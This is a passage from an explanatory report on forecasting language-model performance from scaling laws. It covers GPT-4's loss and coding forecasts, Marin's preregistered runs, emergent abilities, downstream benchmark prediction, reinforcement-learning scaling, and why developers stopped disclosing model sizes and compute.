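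Developers often set the budget before they choose the model's size. Marin is a project that trains language models and publishes its code, data and training logs. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) explains how the team sized its largest model, which has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. The team had 768 chips and a December deadline, which left about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 in reserve. Each week, the team asked whether spending another week speeding up the training code would produce a better model by December than starting the run immediately. They eventually trained on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

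### The GPT-4 forecasts

The best-known forecasts are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained smaller models with the same methods as GPT-4, each using at most 1/10,000 of its compute, and fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to their losses. It measured loss on internal code kept out of the training data. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from the run. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the fitted curve.

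OpenAI also forecast a coding score. HumanEval is a set of problems that ask a model to write short Python functions, and the pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work. From models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

−(average of ln pass rate) = αC^−k.

This formula needs no irreducible term, because the left side is zero when every attempt succeeds. If the left side is 2, the typical pass rate (the geometric mean) is e^−2, or 14%. If more compute lowers it to 1, that rate rises to 37%.

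OpenAI registered these forecasts before training finished, using only information it had before training started. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The published chart shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

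The method works only for problems that every small model solves at least occasionally, since a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. OpenAI suspected that the same relationship held for the harder problems but could not measure it. So the forecast did not cover problems that only a large model can solve, which are often the ones people most want to know about.

OpenAI included one task to show that some abilities are hard to predict. In Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models did worse on it as they grew, so extending their results would have predicted a worse score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

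The charts don't reveal how much compute GPT-4 used. OpenAI divided every compute figure by GPT-4's, so GPT-4 sits at 1, and it did not give the fitted constants. To see what this hides, let G be GPT-4's compute and x = C/G. Then

aC^b + c = (aG^b) × x^b + c.

The rescaling leaves b and c unchanged, and a reader could estimate both from the positions of the points, much as Besiroglu and colleagues recovered data from Chinchilla's chart. But G appears only in the product aG^b, so without a separate value for a, any value of G fits the chart equally well. OpenAI chose not to disclose the compute or the model's size. It also gave no figure for its forecasting error, and it published the forecasts only after it knew the results.

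### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Such a forecast assumes that the large model will be as well tuned as the small ones. OpenAI worked on predictable scaling because it could not tune GPT-4 extensively at full size. A learning rate that suits a small model can be too high for a large one, whose loss would then be higher than forecast.

The usual solution is hyperparameter transfer. Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses, such as the learning rate. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) describes the method as finding the best settings for small models and a law for how those settings change with size.

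Maximal update parametrization, or μP, is a widely studied method that lets developers tune the base learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one. Each number that a layer produces is a sum of products, and a wider layer adds up more of them. Adam, a common optimizer, moves every parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so at the same learning rate, the output of a layer twice as wide changes about twice as much. μP compensates by making the learning rate of such layers inversely proportional to their width, and it also adjusts the parameters' starting values. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) reports that the original experiments carried settings from a model of 40 million parameters to one of 6.7 billion, and that the tuning took only 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model.

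μP does not guarantee good settings when the architecture, the batch size or the length of training changes. Longer runs need a lower peak learning rate, as *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* reports. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research showing that the transfer works mainly in the early stages of training, unless the developer also adjusts weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters towards zero.

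Marin therefore adds its own rule for training length. For Delphi, a series of dense models, it multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion, according to the model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. For a run of 600 billion tokens, this factor is 0.19.

For the model with 535 billion parameters, Dial's team used a formula fitted to its runs:

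learning rate = 0.0876 × tokens^−0.346 × width^−0.345 × √(tokens per step).

This gives a learning rate of 0.00076 for 18 trillion training tokens, a width of 6,144 and 46.1 million tokens per step. That rate applies to the parts of the model trained with Adam, and most of the matrices use a rate 13/3 times as high. Training on twice as much text would lower the learning rate by 21%.

### Predicted and measured loss since GPT-4

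Marin preregisters its forecasts, publishing them before it knows the results. Marin's largest Delphi model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, using about 10²³ FLOP. Marin predicted the model's final loss to within 0.2% from models trained with about 1/300 of the compute.

Marin's next forecast was for a mixture of experts with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. Marin predicted a loss of 2.252, and the finished model's loss was lower, according to Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026), which summarizes a post by Marin co-founder Percy Liang. Dial reports that this model and a later one, Snowball, came within 1% of their loss targets.

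Similar methods work outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a forecast for models of particle-physics data. The researchers fitted a law to small runs and then trained five larger models, with up to 113 times the compute of the largest small run. The predictions were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst.

A forecast that is 1% off can misjudge the compute needed to reach a target loss by a factor of two, because most of a good model's loss is irreducible and extra compute can only lower the rest. In Besiroglu's fit, lowering Chinchilla's loss by 1% would take 2.1 times as much compute, and lowering it by 0.2% would take about 15% more. The exact figures depend on the training recipe and the text.

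The choice of formula can matter as much. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tests two formulas on 245 of the Chinchilla runs. It fits them to models of up to 4 billion parameters and predicts the losses of larger ones. The average error was 1.34% with a power law and 0.79% with a formula that lets the lines bend. The researchers already had the results for the larger models, so this was an easier test than Marin's.

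Marin's 535-billion-parameter run is harder to judge. Before it finished, the team published a predicted score on the Paloma benchmark, based on runs 300 times smaller. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), by Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's engineers, calls the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team planned to keep improving the model during the run. In September, Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) said that the run was matching predictions and going "almost boringly well". Pretraining ended on November 5, after the team had changed the data mixture partway through. If the final score beats the forecast, changes made during the run may be part of the reason.

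Developers can check whether a large run is on course before it ends by comparing its loss curve with curves from smaller models. Comparing its current loss with the predicted final loss isn't enough, because loss is still falling and often drops further as the learning rate decays. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) reports that the loss curves of small and large models line up after rescaling if the models have the same learning-rate schedule, number of tokens per parameter and optimizer timescale, which governs how quickly the effect of old updates fades. Developers can then look into any gap between the curves. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) reports that it is generally possible to estimate a model's final loss from about a third of the way through training.

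### Why forecasts fail

A change in the data alone can make a forecast wrong. Microsoft compared two mixtures of training text, one with about 50% code and one with much more science. At 5 billion active parameters, the science-heavy mixture gave a lower loss on held-out science text. Microsoft then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, using about 20 trillion tokens. The science-heavy model had the lower loss on the same science text for about the first half of training, but the code-heavy model finished with the lower loss.

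Microsoft attributes the result to two sources with many near-duplicates, which supplied 11.8% of the text in the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% in the other. These sources helped small models but had too little variety for a large one. The company now pays more attention to how a mixture's results change with scale. In its next search, the best mixture was still the best with 2.8 times the compute.

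Training can also become unstable. Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model reused a recipe that had worked at 8 billion. Marin reports that training behaved as expected for about 70,000 steps, but with many more loss spikes (sudden jumps in loss) than the smaller model had shown. The team eventually had to change the attention mechanism mid-run. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that, near the end, the team also found that some mathematics data was contaminated and that a flawed method of shuffling the text had shifted the training loss. A forecast from small runs could not have allowed for these problems.

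Before the 535-billion-parameter run, Dial spent weeks looking for faults of this kind. Some were rare, such as an arithmetic error that, in about one run in ten, made part of the output layer collapse roughly once every 10,000 steps. Others appeared only when a setting changed slightly. In a small test model, the largest spike in the embedding's gradient (the signal that tells the optimizer how to change it) was about 6 times the median. A 20% increase in the embedding's learning rate raised that ratio to about 60, and a 40% increase raised it to about 700. Removing a penalty on the output layer's scores caused trouble only in overtrained models, so a series of short runs would have missed the problem.

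Large training runs can finish without a loss spike. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes three mixture-of-experts models, with 6, 26 and 400 billion parameters, that all did so.

Even if the large run goes perfectly, the small runs may not provide enough data to fit the curve accurately. *MiniLingua* (2025), a report on an open one-billion-parameter model, says that its predicted losses were consistent with the measured ones but that more small models, trained with more compute, would have improved the fit. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* found that adding measurements from partway through each small run also helps a great deal.

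Forecasts get riskier the further they extrapolate. Marin's Delphi forecast was accurate at the same distance at which Mlodozeniec and Frei's curves, which fit the data equally well, gave very different predictions. The two results are compatible because Mlodozeniec and Frei were looking for extremes, while Marin had designed its small runs to support a forecast. But a developer can't tell from the quality of the fit alone whether its own forecast will hold, so a medium-sized test run is a sensible check before the largest one.

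## From loss to what a model can do

Marin predicted its models' losses to within 1%, but no one can tell from a loss of 2.252 whether a model can fix a bug or pass a chemistry exam. Loss covers every token in a large body of text, including commas and the endings of familiar phrases, whereas the result on a benchmark question may depend on only a few tokens. Benchmark scores also depend on what the grader counts as correct. To forecast scores on tasks that people care about, known as downstream performance, a developer needs a second formula that relates those scores to loss or compute. That relationship is much less regular than the one between compute and loss.

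### Predicting a score in two steps

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) forecast the scores of two models in the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 family: a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion tokens. They based the forecasts on a "ladder" of 16 small models, one for each combination of four sizes (190 million to 1.3 billion parameters) and four training lengths (20 to 200 tokens per parameter). Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two large models.

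The first step predicts a task loss, which is measured only on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions. For example, one question describes a woman trying to wash a dog, and the correct continuation is that she gets it wet and it runs away again. The task loss here is the number of bits per byte it takes to encode that continuation using the model's predictions, given the question. Bhagia and colleagues fitted Chinchilla's three-term formula to this loss, with separate constants for each benchmark.

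The second step turns task loss, L, into accuracy:

accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

This is an S-shaped curve, and accuracy rises as loss falls if a and k have opposite signs. A model with a high task loss scores about as well as guessing, and one with a very low loss gets nearly everything right. The researchers fitted the curve to about 1,400 measurements from the ladder models, most of them taken partway through training. They then put the loss predicted in the first step into the second formula.

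| Benchmark | 7B predicted | 7B actual | 13B predicted | 13B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (hard school science) | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The MMLU forecasts were off by 0.6 and 0.3 percentage points, which is impressive for an experiment that used so little compute. On ARC-Challenge they were more than 10 points too low, because the first step predicted too high a loss and the second predicted too low an accuracy for a given loss. Across all eight benchmarks, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger.

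Bhagia and colleagues chose tests that made prediction easier. They dropped two benchmarks on which the ladder models' scores didn't rise steadily with scale, and they scored each question by comparing the losses of the full answers. If they had instead shown the models all the options and asked for a letter, the ladder would have had little to extrapolate from, because models only learn to answer that way at several billion parameters.

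### Probability on the wrong answers

The task loss covers only the correct answer, but a multiple-choice score also depends on the wrong ones. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identify this as a major reason for bad forecasts in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* An invented question with four options shows the problem:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
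|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (correct) | 2% | 4% |
| Probability of B | 1% | 5% |
| Probability of C and D together | 1% | 1% |
| Loss on the correct answer | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| A's share of the four options | 50% | 40% |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

(The remaining probability goes to text that isn't one of the options.) Compared with the smaller model, the larger one assigns twice the probability to the correct answer, so its loss is lower. But it also assigns five times the probability to the tempting wrong answer, so it gets the question wrong.

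Schaeffer and colleagues looked for this effect in five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured the correlation between models' scores and their training compute. On ARC-Challenge, when the score was the log probability of the correct answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When the score was the correct answer's share of the probability assigned to the listed options, the correlation was above 0.75 for only 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

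The Brier score gives partial credit by adding up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, but it did little better because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. A good forecast would have to predict how those probabilities change with scale, which Schaeffer and colleagues think may be possible.

### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

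Some scores stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10²³. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing at any size, but Google's PaLM beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

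The next year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) asked *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* and argued that the scoring method creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. Suppose also that the loss on each token halves whenever the model becomes ten times larger (an invented rate, much faster than in real language modeling), and that mistakes on different tokens are independent. The model gets a single token right with probability p = e^(−loss), and all ten with probability p¹⁰:

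| Parameters | Loss per token | One token right | All ten right | Average wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.6 | 20% | 0.00001% | 8.0 |
| 100 million | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 14% | 1.8 |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |

The last column shows steady progress, but a researcher using a test of 100 questions might miss it. The first two models would almost certainly score zero, so the ability might seem to appear at around a billion parameters. Taking the logarithm of the score also reveals the steady progress. The values of −ln for the "all ten right" column are 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, which is a perfect power law. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score used the same transformation.

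Real models behaved much like this on two arithmetic tasks. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo counted the wrong digits in GPT-3's answers instead of requiring a perfect match, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used far more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

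Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and called it incomplete, partly because it doesn't show why the intermediate steps of a solution suddenly improve. They had also found that loss on six of the emergent tasks improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. This is good evidence of progress that the scores didn't reflect, but they couldn't use it to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

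Later experiments found jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, over the course of pretraining. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

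Chance in training also affects what a model can do. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models that differed only in their random seed, which sets, for example, the parameters' starting values. On some tasks the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the proportion in each group changed gradually with scale. A developer that trains one model of each size gets only one sample from each distribution, so a gradual change in the odds of success can look like a sudden jump in ability.

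Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced such jumps to changes inside the model in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied five small models from the Pythia family, with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs with different random seeds for each. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave the correct number stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. The timing varied by seed, but larger models learned the skill earlier on average, and all ten runs of the two largest sizes learned it. The researchers then took the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on, from just after the jump and put them into the version saved just before it. The earlier version gained most of the new ability.

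*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in ability but not all. The real jumps are harder to forecast, because a better metric can reveal progress that a strict score hides but can't help if the small models have made no progress at all.

### How often scores follow a trend

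Scores can depart from a simple curve in ways other than sudden jumps. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 tasks from the overtraining study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or had too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate.

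The choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two datasets, C4 and RedPajama, using a benchmark of questions about short passages. The RedPajama models did better when the models were compared at the same loss on web text, but the C4 models did better when they were compared at the same loss on program code. This is likely because a model can be bad at predicting code and still be good at answering questions about a passage.

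Small differences in procedure also mattered. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell with scale in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean trend in another group's experiments, which offered more answer choices and differed in other details.

The 39% figure describes individual tasks in one set of experiments with fairly small models. Averages over many tasks are smoother, and Lourie and colleagues say better methods may overcome some of the difficulties. Loss is also a better guide when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models with the same training data and the same loss had about the same abilities, even when they differed in size, architecture and tokenizer. However, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites research in which models with identical pretraining loss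 performed very differently on tasks. A developer comparing its own models, all trained on similar data, can still learn much more from loss than an outsider comparing models from two companies.

### Forecasting scores without average loss

Since then, three groups have tried to improve forecasts by replacing average pretraining loss with something else. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), at Apple, went straight from compute to accuracy in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. For models with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, they fitted

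−ln Q = A/C^α,

where Q is accuracy and C is training compute. As in OpenAI's formula for coding scores, there is no irreducible term. For multiple-choice tests they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. With four equally likely options, a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%, because it is halfway from 25% to 100%.

Researchers ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. Using only runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, they predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on school mathematics problems. A more flexible formula that allows the curve to bend had an average error of 2.5 points.

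Krajewski and colleagues also tried the two-step method on their own data and found it less accurate, because the errors of the two steps compound. Their average error is lower than Bhagia's, but the two aren't comparable because Bhagia's forecasts had to extrapolate much further. The OLMo 2 models took about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest model in the ladder. Like OpenAI's coding forecast, the direct law needs small models that can already do the task a little. Krajewski and colleagues left out any result less than 5 points above chance.

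In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed formula with NeuNeu, a small neural network with 19.5 million parameters. It was trained on 144 public training runs, each scored on 66 tasks. NeuNeu predicts the scores over the rest of a run from the scores in the first 20% and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to 256,000 individual tokens of held-out text.

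Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws, which use the same kind of S-shaped curve as the ladder's second step. The logistic laws had an advantage, because Hu and colleagues gave them the true future loss instead of making them predict it. On model families that the forecasters had not learned from, the logistic laws' errors were about four times as large as on familiar ones.

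Hu and colleagues built one version of the network that used only past scores and another that also used average token probabilities. The version without any information about loss did better on eight of the ten benchmarks they report separately. The full version, which used individual token probabilities, beat both on all ten. Two models can have the same average loss but different individual token probabilities. NeuNeu needs measurements from a run that has already started, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue but can't predict in advance what a much larger model will do.

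Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how good a model can become after post-training if its base model had a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected scores for about 7,000 open-weight models and fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of the models at each level of compute should fall below. These are the curve's values for a base model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP:

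| Benchmark | Attainable score |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 54% |
| MUSR (reasoning about long stories) | 54% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% |

To test whether the curves hold over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to older models and checked them against models released in the following months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, new models kept scoring above the curve, so developers were getting more out of the same pretraining compute. The curves describe what open-weight developers had achieved so far, so a new training method could make them too low.

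Base models were already close to the curve on knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro, but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. Post-training can therefore change scores much more on the latter two.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

Much of that change now comes from reinforcement learning, and developers have been using more and more compute for it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) notes that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

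Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether developers can forecast the results. They fitted the share of problems solved, R, to this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the score before it begins, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. As an invented example, suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 10 units. The score is then 40% at 10 units, about 56% at 100 and just under 60% at 1,000, so the first tenfold increase adds about 16 points and the second adds about 3.

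In their main test, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. A curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours of training for a larger mixture-of-experts model remained accurate up to 45,000.

Different training recipes led to different ceilings. In one experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A recipe that looks better at first can end up worse. When Khatri and colleagues let the model generate up to about 32,000 tokens per problem instead of 14,000, it learned more slowly but eventually overtook the version with shorter reasoning. The larger model also outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

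These forecasts cover a much smaller increase in compute than forecasts of pretraining loss. Khatri and colleagues extrapolated to between two and three times the compute used for the fit, whereas Marin extrapolated to about 300 times the compute of its small runs. Khatri and colleagues also tested the model on problems from the same collection as its training problems, so the curves are weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this formula with a simpler one in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the data very well and gave reliable predictions up to twice the compute in mathematics. Predictions for coding and planning were less consistent.

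Pretraining loss still affects how much a model gains from post-training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied both stages in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, using chess because they could control all the training data and check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning compute, pretraining loss predicted the final score well. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster, and a language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics.

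The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning changed with the budget. For a 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. The gains from reinforcement learning also depended on how Shen and colleagues measured success. It consistently raised the share of puzzles solved in one attempt. For all but the smallest model, it barely changed the share solved at least once in 16 attempts, and extra pretraining often helped more. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly made the model more likely to choose good moves it already favored, but on hard ones it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never made before.

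### Longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to make good use of long chains of reasoning, so some of its benefit appears only when a model can use more computation to answer. When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. Each covered roughly a hundredfold increase in compute, though OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes. The score rose from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning, and from about 20% to 80% with more computation for answering.

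On those charts, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improved performance about as much as a threefold increase in the compute used to answer. A developer pays for training once, but pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model. Increasing reinforcement learning was inexpensive while it made up a small part of the training budget. If it already takes as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

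Letting a model attempt a problem repeatedly is another way to use more computation on answering. Krajewski and colleagues measured the share of coding problems that models solved at least once. They found that the negative logarithm of this share falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts, and that it falls faster for models with more training compute. An evaluator comparing two models' scores therefore has to know how many attempts each model had.

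## What developers stopped publishing, their reasons, and what the law requires

In the early 2020s, developers often published the numbers outsiders needed to place a large language model on a scaling curve. For GPT-3, OpenAI gave the sizes of eight models, the largest with 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. It also gave their learning rates and batch sizes, the number of tokens each model processed (300 billion), and the mix of training text: 60% filtered web pages, 22% pages linked from Reddit, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia (rounded). Anyone could calculate from these numbers that training GPT-3 took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepMind was just as open about Chinchilla and also published the fitted constants of its scaling law. Google disclosed that its PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens.

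The GPT-4 report of March 2023 disclosed that the model was a transformer, trained on data that included public and licensed text and then fine-tuned with human feedback. OpenAI gave no further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to share more with third parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

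Google also withheld parameter counts when it released PaLM 2 two months later, TechCrunch noted, though it had given PaLM's. Google said only that PaLM 2 was smaller than earlier models and used "compute-optimal scaling". CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023) soon reported, from internal documents, that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens. If both models were dense, PaLM 2 took about 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, nearly three times as much as PaLM. An outsider who knew only that PaLM 2 was smaller might easily have guessed that it took less compute.

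### What each figure is worth

The withheld figures have different uses, and some are much more sensitive than others:

| Figure | Use to a competitor | Use to an outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, total and active | Estimate what each answer costs the developer, and so how low its prices could go | Compare models of known size |
| Training tokens | See how much text to collect and how far past the optimum to train | Judge whether a model is overtrained and, with the active parameters, calculate its training compute |
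| Training compute | Estimate the budget needed to match the model | Check legal thresholds, and separate the effect of spending from that of better methods |
| Data sources | Collect or license the same text | Look for leaked test questions and for subjects that the data cover badly |
| Fitted constants | Estimate what the developer would gain from more compute | Check the developer's forecasts and make independent ones |
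| Loss on a known text | Measure how far behind its own base model is | Follow progress in pretraining separately from post-training |

Developers can learn very little about how to build a model from its parameter count alone. A rival who learned GPT-4's size in 2023 would still have needed the number of training tokens, the data, the learning rates and the post-training method. Copying a published size could also be a mistake, since Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the parameters.

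But a parameter count can be useful to a competitor. For example, the leaked figures suggest that PaLM 2 needed 37% less arithmetic per token than PaLM. And if a rival's best model turns out to be five times larger than anything a company has tried, the company has good reason to think a bigger model is worth the expense.

Competitors can learn more from more detailed figures. The number of experts each token uses, for example, is a design decision they could copy. The list of data sources and the training recipe are even closer to being the method itself.

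### Competition and safety

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained in two interviews why the company withheld details about GPT-4. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, reports that his main reason was to keep commercial rivals from quickly replicating OpenAI's work. Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, quotes him as saying that GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a very long time to make and that many others wanted to do the same. Sutskever also described training data as a technology and said OpenAI withheld the parameter count for much the same reason as the data. CNBC reported that Google and OpenAI both cited competition.

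Competition is a good reason for keeping the data and the training method secret, but a weaker one for keeping the parameter count secret. It also weakens with time, so it justifies delaying disclosure much better than it justifies permanent secrecy. GPT-4's size might have helped a competitor in 2023, but it would hardly help one now, when developers publish detailed recipes for models with more than a trillion parameters.

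Sutskever told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" but would become more important as models became capable of causing great harm. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly, and that open-sourcing very powerful AI would be a bad idea.

That argument applies most directly to releasing a model's parameters. Anyone who downloads them can run the model and remove its safeguards, which knowing the parameter count doesn't make possible. Publishing the count could still be dangerous if it helped another developer build an equally capable model sooner, but it would probably help little. The danger could be substantial for a full training recipe, especially if it let a careless developer catch up.

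Vincent reports that some observers thought OpenAI wanted to avoid legal liability, since text collected from the web probably includes copyrighted material. Sutskever did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) also suggests that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their data. The risk of lawsuits could explain why a company hides its data sources, but not why it hides a model's size, since a parameter count wouldn't help a copyright holder prove infringement.

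### The critics' case

Many researchers objected to the GPT-4 report immediately. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI told Vincent that people need to know what a model was trained on to predict where it will fail. He compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have trained in snow. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had a business right to secrecy but asked how outside researchers could suggest fixes for a model they knew so little about. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a research scientist at Google, had resigned the month before over what CNBC describes as Google's lack of transparency.

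Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but worried about concentrating power in a few companies. She wanted independent third parties to help decide what developers should release. Sutskever saw merit in the idea that wider study of models would help people develop safeguards, and said this was why OpenAI gave some academic and research institutions access.

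Most of these complaints concern data and methods, so a parameter count would not have answered them. Schmidt's point about data is particularly strong. While checking GPT-4's test results, OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training set, so it left that benchmark out of the report. An outsider without the training data could not have run this check and might have trusted a high score.

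### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose. Its latest edition scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, based on each company's leading model in spring 2025. Nine indicators cover compute, including the hardware, the length of the training run and the energy it used. Four cover the model's basic properties (including size), its detailed architecture, the models it derives from, and the computation it needs to answer.

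| Company | Compute | Model information |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 100% | 75% |
| DeepSeek | 44% | 75% |
| AI21 Labs | 22% | 75% |
| Meta | 22% | 75% |
| Alibaba | 11% | 75% |
| Amazon | 11% | 0% |
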